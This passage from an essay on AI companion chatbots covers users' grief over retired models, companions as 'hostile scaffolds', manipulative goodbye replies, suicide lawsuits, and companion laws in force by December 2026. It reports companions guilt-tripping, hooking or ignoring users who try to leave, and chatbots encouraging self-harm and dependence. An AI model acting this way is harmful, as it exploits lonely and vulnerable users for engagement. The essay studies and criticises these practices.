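In Lai's sample of posts protesting against the first withdrawal, about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users complained that GPT-5 had disrupted their businesses, so *Empathy Is Not What Changed* oversimplifies when it favours reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability.

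Users expressed grief in more than one language. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user recalls crying all morning, and an English-speaking user compares the change to losing a companion. In the Reddit forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, about 17% of posts concerned coping with model updates and loss. One member found the week without GPT-4o "crushing" and counted the day it returned among the best of their life.

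#### Home robots

Embodied, the maker of a talking children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie needed online services to hold a conversation, so families faced being left with a robot that could no longer talk. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from a computer at home.

Carter and colleagues (2020) examined what people wrote on Twitter when robots such as the Mars rover Opportunity stopped working. Readers who saw the messages without identifying details mostly guessed that they were about people. The writers had never talked to the rover, so mournful language in public posts is a poor measure of how attached someone was. Much of the evidence about GPT-4o and Replika also comes from public posts, and it cannot show how long the distress lasted.

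### What users mourn

An exact copy of a companion chatbot may comfort its user as well as the original did, unlike a copy of Inga's engagement ring. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, some users felt that their companion had come back. They cared whether the model behaved as before and still had their shared history, not whether it ran on the same computer. A companion may therefore be irreplaceable to its user even though its maker could copy it perfectly.

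Unlike a lost ring, a companion may keep talking in the same window after its personality has changed. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Some users mourn a companion as a tool, much as a designer might mourn discontinued software that she spent years learning to use. There is also some evidence that people felt they had lost part of themselves. Xygkou and colleagues report that some mourners saw their chatbots as "a part of themselves", but these mourners were still using the chatbots, and the researchers do not quote anyone at length on the point. The finding gives some reason to think that companions can extend the self, but it is weak evidence of what people feel when they lose one.

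In most accounts of grief over a lost companion, users describe losing another person rather than a part of themselves. They gave the companion a name, complained that it had rejected them and wished they had said goodbye. This supports the view that people find it hard to experience a system that replies as an extension of themselves, but it does not show that anyone died. A user could sincerely grieve for a companion while believing that it had never felt anything, because she would have lost the conversations and the routine built around them.

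### How a company should end a companion

If users lose a relationship as well as a product, the company should give them enough notice to prepare. One GPT-4o user wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to say goodbye when given the chance. Companies could offer users that chance without making the character beg them to stay.

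Lai recommends planning for a model's retirement by offering archives, continued access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. An archive would preserve the conversations, and a portable file of instructions and memories would help someone who thinks of her companion as an idea. A user who believes that her companion exists only in GPT-4o would need access to the model itself.

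Users' loss of choice also seems to matter. Among the posts Lai studied, 28% of those that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. Expressions of grief did not differ clearly between the two groups. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a gentler announcement would not satisfy people who mainly object that nobody asked them.

A company can't always keep an old model running. Doing so may be too expensive, or the model may be encouraging some users to harm themselves, in which case giving people a long time to say goodbye would prolong the danger. The company could withdraw the model quickly but still explain why, let people download their conversations and direct those in distress to human help. For a robot, it could also release software that works without the company's servers, preferably before they shut down.

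Chatbots that imitate the dead need the most care, because closing the service could feel to a mourner like a second bereavement. Before Joan uploads anything, a provider should tell her how long it expects to operate and what will happen to her father's messages if it closes. It should also let her end the service herself, keep what she wants and delete the rest, since she may be ready to stop talking to the chatbot well before she can part with the messages.

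## Whose interests the companion serves

The owner of a companion app, unlike the manufacturer of a teddy bear, can still control the product after someone has bought it. The owner can change the companion's personality overnight, charge more for it or sell the whole business. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell the company under court supervision. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says the platform "will be wound down" if no suitable bid comes in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), dozens of state attorneys general then told the court that any sale of the business or its user data would have to address safety and privacy. Someone who has confided in a character for two years could find that a firm she has never heard of holds those conversations.

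Joan's interests often coincide with those of the company that owns the companion. She wants to feel better, and the company wants her to come back. Their interests conflict when she would be better off closing the app but the company would benefit from her staying.

### Hostile and merely harmful scaffolds

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett define a scaffold neutrally as any external structure that changes what a task demands of a person's mind, including her feelings and motives. A scaffold is benign if the change serves her interests, and hostile if it undermines them and serves somebody else's.

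Timms and Spurrett write that hostile scaffolding "has both victims and beneficiaries", so a scaffold can do harm without being hostile. They imagine a calendar that takes more time than it saves, which is bad for its user but benefits nobody. Similarly, if Joan's diary keeps her brooding about the meeting, it is bad for her, but no one earns anything from it.

Their main example is the electronic gambling machine, which helps a player keep playing while the casino takes his money. Timms's dissertation on the same subject, *Hostile Scaffolding* (2022), adds that the beneficiary must be part of the process. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* adds the example of the cigarette, which manufacturers refined in ways that made nicotine more harmful to its users. A funeral director may also make money from smoking, but he doesn't meet Timms's condition because he had no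 part in making the cigarette.

Whether a scaffold is hostile depends on what counts as a person's interests, and Timms and Spurrett offer two ways to decide. The first is to defend a view of what is good for her overall, which she may not know or appreciate herself. The second, which is simpler, is to look only at whether she succeeds at the task. If Joan's task is to calm down and the chatbot calms her, it is benign by the second test. It might still be hostile by the first if the habit gradually led her to lose a friendship and the company profited from that.

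### Whether AI "friends" are hostile

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne argue that language models used as friends are hostile scaffolds because they damage users' overall interests and benefit a company that took an active part in creating and refining them. This active part distinguishes the company from accidental beneficiaries, such as a funeral director who profits from deaths without causing them.

#### Harm to the user

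Possible harms include addictive dependency, deskilling and demotivation. The evidence for all of these is mixed, and nobody has yet shown a loss of skill. Some uses plainly help. Psychiatric Times (2026), for example, describes older adults using chatbots to keep appointments and manage their medication.

So the claim is too strong as a generalisation about users. But on Timms and Spurrett's definition, a scaffold is benign or hostile for a particular person and task, so we can't judge every case by the average. Most people who visit a casino lose only a little money, but a slot machine may still be hostile to the man who loses his rent. Likewise, a companion could be harmless to Joan but hostile to someone who is giving up his friends for it.

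Many users would say that they know their own lives and that the relationship is good for them. Their word should count for a lot, because critics who can always claim that users misunderstand their own interests never have to admit a mistake. It counts for less when the product has affected the user's judgement, just as a gambler's wish to continue in the middle of a session is weak evidence that gambling is good for him. A user's endorsement would be more convincing if she had spent a few weeks without the companion and still thought her life was better with it, and less convincing if she still wanted the companion but no longer much liked it.

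#### Gain to the company

Payment alone can't make a companion hostile, since therapists are paid too, and a therapist with too few clients has a reason to keep one who no longer needs her. The prospect of professional discipline restrains her, as does the fact that therapy normally ends once the client achieves its aim. A therapist who deliberately kept a client anxious in order to keep collecting fees would be a good example of a hostile scaffold.

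A company can also profit by benefiting its users, as a baker does by selling bread people like. In explaining their definition, Timms and Spurrett write that hostile scaffolding serves the other party "by" undermining the user, so a companion meets the definition only if the company gains from the harm itself. One test is to imagine the harm removed. If the company would earn just as much if its users kept their friends, it is not profiting from isolation, even if some users are isolated.

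The company benefits if it is better off than it would have been without the harm, for example because more people pay for another month. This can be true even of an unprofitable company, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows.

#### The company's part in the design

Companies actively shape companions by choosing their personas, training the models and deciding when to send notifications, but this doesn't show that they aim to make users dependent. Much of a chatbot's agreeableness comes from training on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. A developer could therefore make a clingy companion without intending to.

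Timms and Spurrett's account doesn't require anyone to have planned the harm. One of their examples is a firefly that imitates the mating signals of other species to attract males and eat them, presumably without a plan. Something similar could happen if a company tries several versions of a companion and keeps whichever has the longest conversations. If needy messages prolong conversations, the company would be selecting for them even if nobody had written one. Whether companies know about such messages and leave them in place matters more to how much we should blame them than to whether the account applies.

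### The sale of intimacy

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) explain why a company might gain from a user's loneliness. Companion apps sell "friendship-as-a-service". A user whose loneliness ends may stop paying, while one who comes to depend on the companion is worth more to the company because of the money she spends and the data she supplies. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They concede that the interests of companies and users partly overlap, because people pay for things they value, but argue that this no longer holds when a company can increase users' attachment in ways that reduce their wellbeing.

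Muldoon and Parke's title adapts Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, in which people stay attached to a hope that gets in the way of their own good. A user hopes for closeness and becomes attached to a product that cannot return it. Muldoon and Parke also blame the conditions that make the product attractive, such as cuts to mental health services and community facilities, which leave people to buy comfort individually. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described a lack of friends as demand. In remarks reported in Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*, he said that Americans have fewer than three friends on average and need about 15.

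The paradox describes an incentive, and companies don't always act on their incentives. Dating apps also lose customers who find what they were looking for, but an app that never found anyone a partner would soon get a bad reputation. Muldoon and Parke also exclude general-purpose assistants from their argument, because the companies that sell them have different incentives. Most people who turn to AI for comfort use these assistants, as Joan does. The company behind her chatbot also makes money from people who use it for office work and coding, so it has less reason to keep her lonely, though it still wants her to come back.

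### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A user who says goodbye has made clear that she wants to leave, so goodbyes are a good place to look for a conflict of interests. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the most involved conversations on some platforms.

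The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o wrote the user's side, and after four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation. In the most common kind, the companion suggests that the user is leaving too soon. In the other five, it claims to be hurt, presses her with questions, hints at something she will miss, talks as if she needs permission to leave, or ignores the goodbye.

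Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legally stated public purpose, produced no manipulative replies.

This is good evidence that such replies were common in 2025, even in conversations that had barely started, but weaker evidence that the companies wanted them. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wrote him that way. Advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried adverts and had the highest rates, but Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five.

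#### The effect on staying

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot's answer depended on each participant's randomly assigned group. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Wording | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
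| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

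The hint made people curious, while several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their replies. For example, when a chatbot described grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

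In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. A company would therefore not need to build a relationship first.

The extra time was short, less than two minutes even after the hint. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who need to leave. The neutral reply also gave them nothing to respond to. A friend's question, such as "What are you up to tonight?", would probably also prolong a conversation. It is not known whether such replies make people use an app more over months.

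Replies that discourage a user from leaving are still a better example of hostile scaffolding than companionship in general. The user is trying to end the conversation, and the reply makes that harder without giving her any more enjoyment, while a company that sells adverts or subscriptions gets more of her time. This is hostile by Timms and Spurrett's simpler test, although the harm on any one evening is slight.

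#### Whether customers would punish it

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it from an app. Those who read the neutral reply rated their intention to stop using the app at 46 out of 100. The rating was 70 when the companion claimed to be hurt and 74 when it described grabbing the user. These two replies also made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued.

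People recognised the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it made them no more likely to leave or complain. A company that watched its figures carefully would learn to drop the clumsy tactics and keep the one that held people longest, so competition seems unlikely to remove it.

### People in crisis and the lawsuits

A bad reply to a person who is thinking of suicide could do far more harm than a badly designed goodbye, which might waste a minute of someone's time. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and that the chatbots often responded inadequately or in ways that could do harm. Muldoon and Parke also describe companions that encouraged self-harm and eating disorders. These findings show that some systems have failed people in crisis, but not what would have happened to any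 particular person otherwise, which families have tried to establish in court.

Megan Garcia filed the best-known case, in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that the Character.AI app caused his death. The company behind the app, its founders and Google argued that constitutional free speech protections barred her claims and that the app was not legally a product.

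In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, according to the court record described in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Neither ruling was a finding that the app caused the boy's death. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements without a trial.

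Moen reports that by late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The lawsuits may still have changed what companies do. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.ai's chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the company's financial trouble.

OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, including one by a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), those eight allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves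 or others. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds that they accuse the company of fostering emotional dependence and misleading parents. No court had ruled on any of these claims when Moen compiled the record.

The states are using consumer-protection law, so a lot may depend on what OpenAI told the public about safety. Those statements could be easier to prove than the cause of a death, but focusing on them would leave largely unanswered whether ChatGPT makes people dependent.

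### The rules in force in December 2026

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, an operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The operator must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

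California's law, SB 243, has a narrower duty of disclosure. An operator must say that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the enacted text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*), the operator must also publish its crisis procedure. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take measures against sexually explicit material, and suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

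The European Union's AI Act has no separate rules for companions, but some of its general rules apply to them. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

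| Rule | Problem it addresses | Where it applies now |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users may mistake the chatbot for a person | New York, California, Hawaii, the EU |
| Break reminders | Minors may stay in a conversation for hours | California |
| Crisis procedure | Chatbots may respond badly to suicidal users | New York, California, Hawaii |
| Limits on sexual content for known minors | Sexual conversations with children | California |
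| Ban on harmful manipulation | Companies may exploit users' weaknesses | The EU |

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares Hawaii's law with eleven other state laws. All but New York's, California's and Hawaii's take effect in 2027.

#### How well the rules fit the problems

Disclosure helps people who don't know what they are talking to, but most adult users of companions do know. A notice every three hours will also rarely disturb emotional transparency, since even the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged far less than three hours a day. Break reminders have the same limitation. They will reach a teenager who talks to a character all night, but not one who opens the app 20 times a day for five minutes at a time.

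The crisis procedures address the most serious problem. How well they work depends on what happens after the referral, since a standard message can make things worse, as it did for one of the Reddit users in Huang and colleagues' study. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. That seems better than a rule a company can satisfy just by displaying a phone number.

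None of the American rules now in force does much about the commercial incentive to keep adults talking. California came close with an earlier draft of SB 243, which required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use it more, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade groups opposed the bill, and the legislature dropped that requirement before passing it. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers adults, but a company could argue that delaying someone by 90 seconds with a hint does not cause significant harm. The Act also does not name loneliness as a vulnerability.

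#### Newer laws for minors

Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict design when children are involved. According to Tobey and colleagues, many of the state laws that take effect in 2027 require companies to take reasonable measures so that companions don't offer minors points for staying or discourage them from seeking help from adults. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

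When rules protect only users a company knows are minors, the company can avoid them by not finding out users' ages. California and New York both tried to fix this in the autumn of 2026. California's SB 1119 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's new law, in force from 1 January 2027, bans twelve categories of unsafe features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

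The New York law also covers more than companion apps. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to what the user says, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. General-purpose assistants seem to fit that description. Covering them is sensible because many people use them for comfort, but adults will have to prove their age to keep some features. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that companies must offer at least one way to do this without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards.

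Courts may overturn some of the state laws. A federal executive order has directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The Garcia ruling left open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. If a court decides that it does, that court might strike down rules about what a companion may say to someone who is leaving.

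### Designing companions for the user's interests

Developers could avoid some of these problems without waiting for a law. The simplest change would be to let users end a conversation when they want to, as Flourish already does. A company could have its model say goodbye when the user does. An outsider could check whether it does by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test, which needs only a few hundred short conversations per app.

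#### Measuring what happens over months

A harder change would be to stop judging companions by how much people like each conversation. A developer who relied on ratings from the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have chosen a warm model and missed that its appeal later faded.

Software companies routinely give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. They could do the same with a companion and ask consenting users, three and six months later, how lonely they are, how often they see friends and how they cope when the companion isn't there. This would be slow, and unhappy users might not answer. The company would also have to decide in advance what to do if the version that people used most left them worse off.

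Testing the replies is quicker. The Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* presents a benchmark for mental health conversations that assesses whether a model supports users' autonomy and reflection or encourages dependence. It could catch an obviously possessive reply before release. But it doesn't measure how replies affect people, so a reply could score well and still be one of the reasons Joan hasn't rung her friend by the fiftieth evening.

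#### How warm to make it

People in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most attached when the companion was moderately warm. A developer who made an effusive companion less warm might make it more pleasant and harder to give up.

Developers may do better to adjust the parts of a chatbot's warmth separately. A chatbot can be polite, patient and attentive without claiming that it missed someone or had a bad day. Kirk and colleagues' trial varied all of these together, so it can't show which of them people became attached to. Developers also have reason to reduce sycophancy, whatever tone they choose.

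#### Encouraging human contact

If Joan has spent half an hour describing the rebuke, the chatbot could ask whether there is anyone she would like to tell, and offer to help her write the message. Li's trial with first-year students gives some reason to expect this to help, but it tested contact with a person, not a chatbot's advice to seek it, which people might ignore.

Suggesting that a user call a friend could also hurt. It may remind someone who has nobody to call that they are alone, or seem dismissive to someone who has just confessed something shameful. A companion would do better to ask first who is in the user's life. If the user has no one, a local group or a helpline might be more useful. The company has the least incentive to make such suggestions, because each one that succeeds may shorten the conversation.

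### What developers say they do

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. It described the worrying pattern as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is reasonable because it does not treat every user who is fond of the model as a problem.

When the eight states sued, OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that "no system can be perfect". It had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, in August 2026. These measures deal mainly with minors and long sessions, so they would do less for an adult who talks to ChatGPT briefly every night instead of to her husband.

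The companies that sell companionship have more at stake. Replika advertises "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi, another companion app, advertises one with "a Soul", as Muldoon and Parke note. A company that advertises this way will find it awkward to tell customers not to rely on its product. In its bankruptcy notice, Character.AI promised to keep the experience "safe and engaging", but a buyer would decide whether to keep that promise.
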